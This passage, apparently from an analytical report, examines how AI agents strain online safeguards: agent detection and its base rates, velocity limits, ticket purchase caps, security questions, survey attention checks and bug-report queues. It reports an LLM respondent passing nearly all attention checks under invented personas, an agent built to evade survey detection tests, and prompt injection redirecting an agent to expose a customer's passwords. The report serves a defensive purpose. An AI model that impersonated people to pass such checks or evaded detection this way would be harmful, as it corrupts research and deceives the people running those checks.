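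Wang and colleagues studied more people, but all were undergraduates at one university. A student who grew up with a laptop probably types and scrolls differently from an 80-year-old customer. Fayolle and colleagues' data on human users came from two Linux computers that the researchers themselves used from four locations.

When Wang and colleagues trained their program on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 from behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. This score also counts mistaking one agent for another as an error, so it may understate how well the program tells agents from people. Adding browser traits raised the F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents ran on a handful of test computers and the students used their own, so the program could have learned to recognise the researchers' machines. That would not help a real site if an agent and its owner used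 the same laptop.

Detection may also be too slow. Accuracy from behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, but most of the agents finished a task within that time. A shop might not be sure that its visitor was an agent until after the agent had paid. With browser traits included, one minute was enough.

All three studies also tested their detectors on software used in training. Wang and colleagues' program has no category for an unfamiliar agent, so it must label one as either a person or one of the seven agents it knows. Agents also keep changing. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools alter noticeably within a four-month study, and ChatGPT Agent's browser traits changed while Wang and colleagues were studying it. Both teams expect agent developers and the people who build detectors to keep adapting to each other. Their figures come mostly from agents that weren't trying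 to look human.

The most serious problem is that agents are so rare that even an accurate detector would flag mostly people. Arkose, as reported above, counted about one named agent per 5,200 protected sessions. Suppose a site has 5.2 million sessions, of which 1,000 come from agents, and its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 990 agents and about 52,000 people, so about 98% of the flagged sessions would belong to human customers. If one agent in a hundred was working for a thief, about ten of the roughly 53,000 flagged sessions would come from thieves' agents.

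The detector could flag no more than about one person in 5,250 if at least half of the visitors it flagged were to be agents. To show that a detector is that accurate, a researcher would need to test it on roughly 16,000 visits by people without it flagging any of them. None of the three studies included nearly that many. The requirement becomes easier to meet as agents become more common, so detection may become more useful even as it becomes more difficult. If a tenth of visitors were agents, the same detector would be right about 92% of the time when it flagged one.

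A site can use a weak detector if being flagged has only minor consequences for customers. Flagging 52,000 customers does little harm if the site only logs the result, but a great deal if it stops those customers from paying. Sites should demand much better evidence for these methods before using them to refuse people than before using them to estimate how many agents they have.

### What the checks cost people

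People took an average of 33.1 seconds to solve a TuringSpace task and 31 seconds to solve one of the *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. If a shop showed a TuringSpace task to 100,000 customers, they would spend about 920 hours on it in total, and at the reported 94.1% success rate, about 5,900 would fail at the first attempt. More might fail in practice, because that rate comes from three of the researchers, who had no time limit and were not typical shoppers, although they hadn't built or reviewed the tasks.

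As models improve, puzzle designers have to look for tasks that models still do badly, but the GestaltBench results show that people may do those tasks badly too. Distorted text had the same weakness, since designers could always make it harder for programs to read by making it harder for everyone to read.

The burden falls most heavily on disabled people. A blind customer can't solve a puzzle made only of pictures, and someone with a tremor may know where the sofa should go but be unable to drag it there. The scores above don't show how often this happens, because groups of three researchers, seven users or 56 students can't represent the range of disabilities among a bank's customers. A site that offers an alternative, such as a spoken test, must make sure programs can't pass that one either.

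Silent checks remove the puzzle but may misjudge some of the same people. Wang and colleagues found that continuous mouse movement was one of the strongest signs of a human. A customer who finds a mouse difficult and navigates by keyboard might show none. Somebody who dictates may enter a whole sentence at once, which could resemble an agent filling in a form. These examples are inferences from the signals, not measured error rates, but customers refused for these reasons would have no idea why. Fayolle and colleagues cite earlier research that raised concerns about accessibility and privacy, since a site has to record how people behave to judge them.

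Some disabled customers may also want an agent because a site is hard for them to use. Recognising that agent correctly wouldn't help them if the site then blocked it. A phone line or a member of staff who can complete the purchase would be a better remedy than a more accurate detector.

### A test that would settle the question

A convincing field test would take place on working sites, and the researchers would know for certain whether each visitor was a person or an agent. Several thousand customers could agree to take part on their own devices. They would shop or bank for themselves on some days, chosen at random, and give the task to an agent on the others. The group would have to include enough older people and enough people who use screen readers, dictation or keyboard navigation for the researchers to report their results separately.

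Sellers of detection software would submit their products before the test began and couldn't adjust them afterwards. The test should include some agents released after submission, because a site will always face software that is new to its detector. An independent body, such as a regulator or a university, would hold the record of which visits came from agents and which from people.

The most useful figure would be the share of agents each product detected while wrongly flagging no more than one person in 5,000. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because if agents were as rare as Arkose reported, a product that labeled every visitor human would be more than 99.9% accurate. The researchers would also count the customers who gave up at a check, and track payments for several months until disputes had come in. They could then compare fraud in sessions with and without the check.

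If a product still caught nine in ten new agents under those conditions, sites could reasonably rely on it to apply separate rules to agents. If it caught only already familiar agents, it would do little more than a signature does, and with less certainty. The researchers would have to repeat the test every few months because the tools changed so much during a single study.

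## Do speed and volume still separate abuse from ordinary use?

Velocity checks and rate limits count events and act when the count is higher than an honest customer would normally produce. They are cheaper and simpler than a detector because they don't have to tell an agent from a person. But they work only if honest customers and abusers produce different counts, and honest customers' counts could change when they use agents.

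### How the counting works

Both controls have four parts. The key is what the system groups events by, such as a card number, an account, a device or a network address. The window is the period over which it counts events, the threshold is the highest count it accepts, and the action is what it does when the count exceeds the threshold. If a bank allows five payments on one card in ten minutes and holds the sixth until the customer confirms it, the key is the card number, the window is ten minutes, the threshold is five and the action is a hold.

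Many rate limits use a refilling allowance instead of a fixed window. An account starts with b requests and regains r per second, so in t seconds it can make at most b + rt. With 20 requests to start and one more every ten seconds, a visitor can open 20 pages at once but no more than 380 in an hour. This allows a customer to open many tabs at once but still limits a program that copies pages all day.

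These counts were informative because honest users acted at human speed, which kept their counts low. Filling in a payment form takes most people a good part of a minute, and deciding what else to buy takes longer. Somebody with 10,000 stolen card numbers needs thousands of attempts to find the ones that work. The gap was so wide that a bank could set its threshold almost anywhere inside it and get good results.

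### An example with and without agents

Suppose a shop has 100,000 sessions, of which 500 are fraudulent, and people run all the legitimate ones. Its velocity rule catches 475 of the fraudulent sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,500 legitimate ones, so about 83% of its flags are correct. If agents instead ran 10% of the legitimate sessions, and the rule flagged 30% of those because agents are faster or retry more often, only about 13% of its flags would be correct.

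| | People only | 10% of legitimate sessions by agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent sessions flagged | 475 | 475 |
| People wrongly flagged | About 100 | About 90 |
| Customers' agents wrongly flagged | 0 | 2,985 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 13% |

The rule catches 95% of the fraud in both cases, so a shop that watched only its fraud losses would notice no change. Rolfe, in *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention*, explains that the lost sales are also hard to see because a wrongly refused purchase produces no dispute and no chargeback (a payment that the bank reverses after a complaint). The argument comes from Chargebacks911, which sells software for handling disputes, but its bookkeeping is correct.

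The 10% and 30% figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on both. If the rule flags 30% of honest agents, more than half of its flags will be wrong once agents exceed about 1.3% of legitimate sessions. Their current share is mostly well below that. At the rate Arkose reported, one named agent per 5,200 protected sessions, the shop would see about 19 honest agents and wrongly flag six of them. In that case, 82% of its flags would be right. Shops that already attract many agents, as John Lewis does in its searches, may pass the 1.3% threshold much sooner.

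### Whether authorised agents remove the signal

FICO, which sells fraud detection to banks, argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that the use of agents "kills velocity as a signal." It reasons that velocity indicated risk because no person could make hundreds of transactions in a few seconds, but an authorised agent can do so legitimately.

Agents seem likelier to trigger controls that count requests than controls that count payments, at least while they mostly do ordinary shopping. They may be able to make hundreds of payments in seconds, but few households want that many purchases. An agent that compares thirty hotels might load several hundred pages and then pay once. That could easily exceed a rate limit on page requests, while the number of payments would be typical of a human shopper.

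FICO is more persuasive about how little anyone knows. It says that no baseline exists for normal agent behaviour and that the data behind current fraud models include no purchases by agents. It recommends its own model, which learns each customer's pattern from the order of past activity and so doesn't need an industry-wide baseline. But such a model can still use velocity, by comparing customers' speed with their own past speed rather than with a general human limit. It would be least reliable in the week a customer starts using an agent, because the customer's past activity would poorly predict the agent's.

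The reply to FICO is to set limits for each mandate or each agent. According to Rolfe, Chargebacks911 wants merchants to ask whether the agent had permission, what the limits were, and whether the purchase matched. A mandate records what the customer authorised, so the bank can take its threshold directly from it. A mandate for a single pair of shoes allows one purchase at any speed, while one for groceries might allow forty orders a month. The bank doesn't have to guess how quickly people shop, and it can be stricter about the shoes and more relaxed about the groceries than any general rule would be.

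This works only if banks count by the right unit. A limit on an agent company's signing key would count all of that company's customers together, as banks once did with the users of financial apps. But if banks counted only by mandate, they could miss a software fault that sent thousands of agents to the same dishonest shop, because each agent could stay within its own mandate while the total was alarming. Banks would also have to keep counting by shop and by agent product.

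The reply also depends on how many honest agents carry mandates. Suppose that 80% of those in the example do, and that the new limits wrongly flag only 0.5% of them. Wrong flags fall from about 3,075 to about 726, but still only 40% of all flags are right, because the rule keeps flagging honest agents without mandates. If every honest agent carried a mandate, 77% of flags would be right. Both percentages are optimistic because they exclude fraudsters who obtain mandates.

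Another option is to adjust the threshold as traffic changes. Thoma, whose company sells identity data, expects fixed thresholds to work poorly because honest and malicious agents both adapt, and recommends models that keep learning. In financial markets, letting an automated system set its pace by what everyone else is doing has had alarming results.

### What securities trading did

Programs were ordinary clients in securities trading long before agents began shopping for people. On 6 May 2010, in the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost 1,000 points in 20 minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, officials attributed the crash to the snowball effects of one firm's large trade in E-Mini futures (contracts on the S&P 500 share index).

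According to the regulators' final report, that firm's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This was a kind of rate limit, but the limit rose with trading volume, which grew as other programs rapidly traded the same contracts back and forth. The program therefore sold faster as the market got worse. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

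People could hardly have kept up with trading during the flash crash of May 6, 2010. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) describes record traffic at the New York Stock Exchange, where for more than five minutes quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or worse. The selling program tied its pace to market volume, and a bank that tied its velocity threshold to agents' average activity would risk the same error. The threshold would rise during a mass malfunction, so some limits have to stay fixed.

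The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, that November. The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or let their clients do so. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires these brokers to limit their financial exposure systematically. The controls must be automatic and must act before the trade, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra. Brokers have to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside sensible bounds on price and size, or look like duplicates. They also test the controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies them every year, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. A broker can apply these controls without knowing whether a person or a program placed the order.

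Such a rule did not protect Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. SEC (2013) found that Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which set off a defective function in the system that sent its orders to market, and the system could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held an unwanted position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

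Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had financial limits, but it had not linked the account that received the trades to the automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure, so those controls did not count the trades. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left its system with the orders that entered it. Since 212 orders went in and 4 million came out, even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault in the first second or so.

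Trading firms and their regulators replaced human pace with several controls, most of which have a plausible equivalent for agents that shop.

| What human pace used to provide | What replaced it in trading | Possible equivalent for agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk could enter only so many orders | A cap on messages and orders | A rate limit for each mandate |
| A trader would notice an absurd price or quantity | Price and size limits before each trade | A check of price and quantity before each payment |
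| Losses grew slowly enough for a manager to step in | A capital limit across the whole firm | A spending cap across all of a customer's mandates |
| Colleagues could tell a trader to stop | A kill switch that cancels open orders and blocks new ones | A single command that revokes every mandate |
| A tired trader would pause | A throttle on repeated trades | An approval step after a set number of purchases |

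EU rules that have applied since 2018 require a throttle on automated trading. After a set number of repeated executions, a firm's trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This velocity check is designed for software that can run without rest, and it requires a person only when something may have gone wrong.

The comparison with trading has limits, mainly because Knight's software was faulty rather than dishonest. Trading controls cap the damage any client can do, whatever the client's motives, so they would reduce what a fraudster could steal but wouldn't identify the fraudster. Brokers also know who their clients are, and regulators can punish brokers, as they did when Knight paid a $12 million penalty. A shop has no similar power over an anonymous visitor. It also can't see what the same agent is buying elsewhere, while a broker can see every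 order a client sends through it.

A wrong refusal also takes a shopper more effort to resolve, relative to what is at stake. A professional trader can ring the broker and ask for a higher limit, while a customer whose agent can't buy a $30 kettle will probably give up on that shop. But a cardholder can dispute a payment weeks later, whereas Knight had to keep most of its trades.

### Ticket caps and the wrong key

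Concert ticket sales provide a lot of evidence about what happens when people get around a volume limit. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, forbids circumventing the controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people buy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021 and has brought several bigger ones since August 2025.

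The FTC says that the ticket sellers Ticketmaster and AXS don't just count purchases per account, but also monitor whether they come from unique cards, email addresses, phone numbers and network addresses. Yet the agency alleges that three brokers bought far more than the posted limits by spreading their purchases over many accounts.

| Concert | Broker | Accounts | Tickets | Average per account | Posted limit |
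| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor Swift, March 2023 | Key Investment Group | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Bruce Springsteen, September 2023 | Key Investment Group | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Beyoncé, October 2023 | REPS & Co. | About 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 | 4 to 8 |
| Metallica, tickets bought from September 2024 to March 2025 | Elite Events | 75 | 277 | 3.7 | 6 |

*Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) gives the figures for Key Investment Group, and *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) gives those for REPS, but both sets are allegations. Elite Events settled in July 2026, agreeing to $10.7 million in penalties but paying only $300,000 because it couldn't afford the rest.

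For Swift and Metallica, the average account stayed within the limit, so a per-account cap could have worked as designed and still let one broker buy 273 seats. For Springsteen, the average was above the limit, so the cap apparently failed even to limit purchases per account.

None of this needed AI. The FTC says that Elite Events employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets, and Giacomazzo reports that REPS allegedly hired workers in the Philippines. REPS made a profit of about $109 per Beyoncé ticket, which pays for plenty of human labour, but only about $22 per ticket at a Pitbull concert in Syracuse, where it allegedly used 700 accounts. If agents make this work cheaper, the effect may appear first at concerts like Pitbull's, where wages take a bigger share of the profit.

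Key Investment Group argued that the BOTS Act didn't apply because it used no bots. On 29 April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument, noting that the law covers "any person" and mentions bots only in its nickname. The judge wrote that people "who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish" can cause the same harm. The decision lets the case go ahead but doesn't establish that the broker broke the law. In June a Maryland judge also dismissed a separate suit that ticket resellers had brought against one of the FTC's cases, as Koenig (2026) reports in *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*.

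This reading suits a world with agents because it makes the purchase limit matter more than whether the buyer is a person or software. A fan whose agent buys two tickets hasn't exceeded a limit of four. The agent could still cause legal trouble if it circumvented a control that protects the order of the queue, and the seller's terms may ban agents anyway.

A cap can also fail because the seller doesn't enforce it. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, which earn fees when brokers resell tickets on their platform. The complaint says an internal review found that five brokers had 6,345 accounts and 246,407 tickets. It also quotes an executive's email saying the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy", and alleges that in 2021 Ticketmaster decided against outside identity checks because they were "too effective".

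Ticketmaster calls the FTC's suit misguided, but a judge refused to dismiss it, as Houghton (2026) reports in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*. In its answer, Live Nation accuses the FTC of distorting the law and punishing Ticketmaster for what scalpers did, according to Houghton (2026) in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*. If the allegations are true, Ticketmaster already knew how to count purchases by broker rather than by account, and a better velocity check would have made little difference unless the company had a reason to use it.

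### Card testing and very small payments

Card testing means running many stolen card numbers through a shop's checkout to learn which ones still work. Each number may appear only once or twice, so counting attempts per card catches little of it, and card networks also count attempts per shop. Under the monitoring programme Visa introduced in 2025, a shop exceeds the limit if at least 300,000 of its payment attempts in a month look like testing and those make up at least 20% of its total. The shop's bank may then have to pay penalties. A separate Visa rule lets a shop retry most declined payments up to 15 times in 30 days.

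The cap on retries should still work well with agents, since it doesn't depend on speed. An agent that keeps trying a declined card will reach the limit of 15 like any other customer. The monitoring programme is more prone to error because Visa's software has to classify which attempts look like testing, and it could misclassify honest agents' retries as attacks. But few shops would reach the 300,000 threshold through such errors alone. The high threshold protects honest shops but misses smaller attacks, which the shops and banks must catch themselves.

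Agents could make speed and volume less reliable signs of abuse if they change what an ordinary payment looks like. Prem Munday works on new payment technology at the Bank of England. In a post on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog, Munday expects agents to pay, return goods and claim refunds faster than people do, and to split complex tasks into many small payments. Munday asks whether payment systems should support this, and warns that agents might retry in unexpected ways or send excessive requests. Munday therefore calls for guardrails and for ways to detect payments that an agent makes in error. The post gives Munday's own views and has no data on how often any of this happens.

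Suppose an agent researching a holiday pays two cents each for 400 articles in one afternoon. A rule that allows 20 payments an hour would stop it almost immediately, although all 400 articles would cost only $8. A daily spending cap of $20 would let the research finish and still limit a thief to $20. It wouldn't help against card testing, in which a fraudster wants to know whether a card works and hardly cares about the amount. Banks would therefore need to limit each customer's spending and also count payment attempts at each shop. They could also avoid much of the problem by combining small payments into one daily charge, as London's transport system does with fares.

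### Counting without knowing who is there

Most of these counts require a site to recognise the same visitor again, which means tracking people. Cryptographers have designed credentials that enforce a limit without this. One design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It works roughly as follows:

1. An issuer checks that a visitor qualifies, perhaps by having a paid account, and provides one credential. The credential contains a secret that the issuer never sees.
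2. For each request, the visitor's software picks an unused number between 1 and the limit, N. It computes a tag from the secret, the number and a label for the occasion, such as today's date.
3. The software sends the tag with a mathematical proof that the number is within the range and the tag is correct. The proof reveals neither the number nor the secret.
4. The site accepts the request unless it has already seen that tag.

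Each credential can produce only N different tags per occasion, so request N + 1 has to repeat one, and the site refuses it. Different tags look unrelated, so the site can't use them to tell whether two requests came from the same visitor. If a ticket seller set N to 4 and used a concert's name to identify the occasion, this would enforce a four-ticket limit without letting the seller link a fan's purchases through the credential.

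The count is exact, but it is kept per credential, so a broker with 1,300 credentials would have 1,300 allowances, just as REPS allegedly had with its accounts. To prevent this, the issuer would have to give each person only one credential, as in the proposal for personhood credentials, and would face the same problem of people lending theirs for a fee. The privacy protection also means that a site that discovers abuse can't look back through the same visitor's earlier requests. These credentials therefore suit page views and searches better than bank payments, where the bank has to know whose account it is charging anyway.

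### What data would settle the question

FICO and its critics disagree about how often a velocity rule flags honest agents, which can be measured. The example assumed 30%, but the true figure could be 2% or 60%, and it probably differs between buying groceries and comparing flights. Visa and Mastercard are well placed to measure it because they register agents and see payments across many shops. They could publish how many payments people, authorised agents and confirmed fraudsters make per hour, counted by card, by account and by mandate.

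If authorised agents mostly pay as often as people do, banks can keep their payment thresholds and FICO is wrong about velocity. If agents resemble fraudsters when payments are counted by card but not when they are counted by mandate, banks can fix the problem by counting by mandate instead. FICO would be right only if agents' and fraudsters' counts overlapped whichever way banks counted payments.

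Banks would also need to learn how many of the payments they refuse are fraudulent, since refused payments never lead to disputes. A bank could let through a random 1% of its flagged low-value payments and wait several months for complaints. If it had 10 million sessions like those in the example with agents, it would flag about 355,000 and let through about 3,550. That sample is large enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about one percentage point, but the bank would lose money on roughly 475 fraudulent payments.

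A ticket seller could require verified identity at randomly chosen concerts and use ordinary account limits at the rest. It could then compare how many tickets are listed for resale, how many fans abandon the purchase, and how many accounts belong to each verified buyer. Ticketmaster could run this test more easily than anyone, but it earns fees on resales.

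## Do memory and effort still limit what one person can do?

A ticket broker with 1,300 accounts needs 1,300 sets of login details and enough workers to use them. Most people would find that too much trouble, but an agent can store any number of passwords and doesn't get bored. Security questions failed for other reasons before agents arrived, but survey checks and reporting queues, which rely on attention and effort, have developed problems more recently.

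### Security questions and lockouts

A security question works only if the owner still remembers the answer years later and nobody else can guess it. Long before agents existed, *It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) cast doubt on both assumptions by testing the questions that the four most popular webmail providers used for resetting passwords. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. Acquaintances they wouldn't have trusted with their password guessed 17% of the answers.

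Google had far more data, and its analysis covered hundreds of millions of questions and answers (Google, 2015). *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015), the first large study of such questions in real use, found them much less secure than passwords that users choose themselves. A single guess at an English-speaking user's favourite food would be right 19.7% of the time (Google, 2015). Users trying to recall their own answer to that question succeeded in 74% of attempts after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*. Some users had given false answers to make them harder to guess, but they chose such predictable ones that guessing became easier.

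The current *Digital Identity Guidelines* from the US standards body NIST (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) do not allow security questions as a way to prove identity. NIST writes the guidelines for federal agencies, but many companies follow them too.

Account lockouts, which rely on owners needing fewer tries than guessers, have lost less of their effectiveness. NIST's limit is a generous 100 wrong attempts in a row on one account. 100 guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, whether a person or a program makes them. The protection is weaker if the owner chose a common password.

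### When an agent does the remembering

With password managers, customers already don't have to remember their passwords. An agent with access to someone's email and files may also have the answers to their security questions, such as a first school on an old form or a mother's maiden name in a family tree. The agent would probably answer more reliably than its owner, given how quickly people in the Google study forgot their answers. But a correct answer would then show only that someone can use the customer's records. If an attacker redirects the agent through prompt injection, both the password and the answers may be exposed, so a bank that counts them as two separate checks effectively has one.

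Agents also make different mistakes at login. A forgetful customer tries two or three variants and usually gets one right. An agent enters the stored password exactly, so if the customer has since changed it, every retry will fail, and repeated retries could lock the customer out. A bank that recognises a signed agent could ask the customer to reconnect it after one failure. Better still, the bank could give the agent its own credential, which the customer could restrict or cancel without changing the password. Storing the password where the agent can't read it, as Meta says Muse does, may protect the password, but a misdirected agent could still log in.

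Limited memory also restricts how many people one person can pretend to be. Somebody who answers a survey as an invented 60-year-old from Ohio has to remember that person's age, income and family for the next forty questions, then start again as somebody else, whereas software can store the details.

### Attention checks in online surveys

Survey companies pay people small sums to answer questions online, and some click through without reading. Researchers try to catch them with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, which anyone who is reading will follow. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that these checks worked when the main concern was human error.

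Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent on 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built the respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. In each run it had a record of its earlier answers and a randomly generated identity, including an age, an income and a home state. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and never failed 18 of the 20 checks.

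Its answers were also consistent with each other. Respondents with higher assigned incomes reported higher rents, and those over 65 spent no time at children's sports events because their children had grown up. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents, instructed to favour one candidate, could have changed which candidate led national polls just before the 2024 US election. Those polls averaged about 1,600 people and the race was close, so changing the result of a typical survey would take more respondents. Even without such instructions, an agent's answers are of little use to a researcher. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used.

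Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey is much easier than getting into one repeatedly. On a well-run platform, they say, an agent would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid checks across many surveys, which Westwood didn't test. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. PNAS, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

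In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon, the Prolific employee, adds that fraud pays only at scale, and that platforms prevent fraud at that scale by allowing one account per person and controlling how many surveys each receives. Verasight, another panel firm, similarly proposes repeated validation of participants and a cap on surveys per person in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). Both firms sell access to their participants, so they have a commercial interest in defending their quality. Their argument is plausible, but they largely concede Westwood's point about attention checks, which Gordon calls the bare minimum of fraud detection.

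Estimates of how many agents take surveys vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study, led by Gordon, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. The study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Westwood objected that outsiders can't examine Prolific's detection tool.

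Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. The samples were small, with at most 205 respondents per platform, and some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted them in.

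One expert, who knew the tests in advance, built an agent that the researchers never detected. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned only $1, and took 22.5 minutes instead of about eight. A determined cheat can therefore get past the tests but would lose money, at least until AI models become cheaper to run, though someone who wanted to distort a poll might accept the loss.

### Effort as an unwritten rate limit

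A survey platform can decide how many surveys to offer, but offices that take complaints or reports from the public often have only the tedium of writing to limit how many they receive.

The maintainers of curl, a free, widely used tool for transferring data, lost that protection. They had run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. AI made plausible reports easy to write, and many described flaws that didn't exist. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work well because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

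The curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, saying that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Yet Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

curl kept receiving reports without the reward. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing to find flaws in important software so that maintainers could fix them. In November Stenberg said that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic through the project. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. The other nine were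 still awaiting assessment. Since 26 October curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Poireault gives these figures from an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck:

| Entries in Anthropic's ledger, 2 November 2026 | Number |
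| --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic (2026) reports a higher rate of about 12%, or 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. KIberblick explains that Anthropic's count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if the ledger doesn't mark it as fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a reason to prefer its own figure. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

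VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 4,613 of the entries after 8 September. Many maintainers had therefore had less than two months to respond and weren't necessarily ignoring the entries.

Anthropic also says that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this rate counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. A maintainer may spend an afternoon on such a report and have nothing to repair. The rate also covers only about 17% of all findings, according to KIberblick. It is weak evidence about the unreviewed reports, nearly 5,000 of which Anthropic had sent to maintainers who asked to receive everything.

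### Worthless reports and valid ones

Reports of imaginary flaws and reports of real ones can both fill a queue, but they need different remedies. Suppose volunteers can check 10 reports a week and 30 arrive, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. If 24 of the 30 are worthless, a filter that removed them would leave six, which the volunteers could check with time to spare. If 24 are valid, even a perfect filter would remove only six, and the backlog would still grow by 14 a week.

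Volunteers with too many valid reports need more help or less work per report. Whoever sends a report could include a tested fix, check for duplicates first and start with the most dangerous flaws. A company that finds thousands of flaws could also pay people to check and repair them. Anthropic, too, described itself as limited by its "human capacity to validate these findings". By 8 October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000.

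An office can learn which problem it has by thoroughly checking a random sample of 100 submissions, which would estimate the share that are valid to within about 10 percentage points. Its past rejection rate is less reliable because tired reviewers may have rejected good reports.

### What could replace effort

A refundable deposit can discourage worthless reports without costing careful people much. Suppose a bounty pays $500 for a valid report. If a report takes $200 worth of work, writing it makes financial sense only if the chance of success is above 40%. If AI cuts that cost to $1, a chance above 0.2% is enough. With a $25 deposit that the reporter loses if the report is invalid, the expected gain is 500p − 25(1 − p) − 1 dollars, where p is the probability that the report is valid. This is positive only if p is above about 5%. Someone who sends reports with a 2% chance would lose an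 average of $15.50 on each, while a careful researcher with a 60% chance would still expect to gain $289.

The deposit suits curl less well now that the project pays no bounty. Volunteers would lose $25 for a wrong report and earn nothing for a correct one. Some would stop reporting, especially students and people in poorer countries. Maintainers could return the deposit for honest mistakes, but they would have to decide which mistakes were honest.

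A fee that everyone pays excludes more people. In 2013 employment tribunals in Great Britain began charging claimants £390 for simple claims that went to a hearing and £1,200 for most others. Someone owed £400 in wages had to risk £390 to recover it, however good the claim was. Claims fell by roughly two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court noted that the share of claims that succeeded also fell, when it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred bad claims. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), it ruled the fees unlawful because they kept people from justice. Poorer claimants could apply for a reduction, but the court found that this didn't make the fees affordable for everyone.

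Reputation costs no money but takes time to earn. A project could start with reports from people who had sent good ones before. A newcomer who found a serious flaw would then wait behind them, and one large company with a good record could fill the queue. Reputation also does little to stop someone who can escape a bad record by opening a new account.

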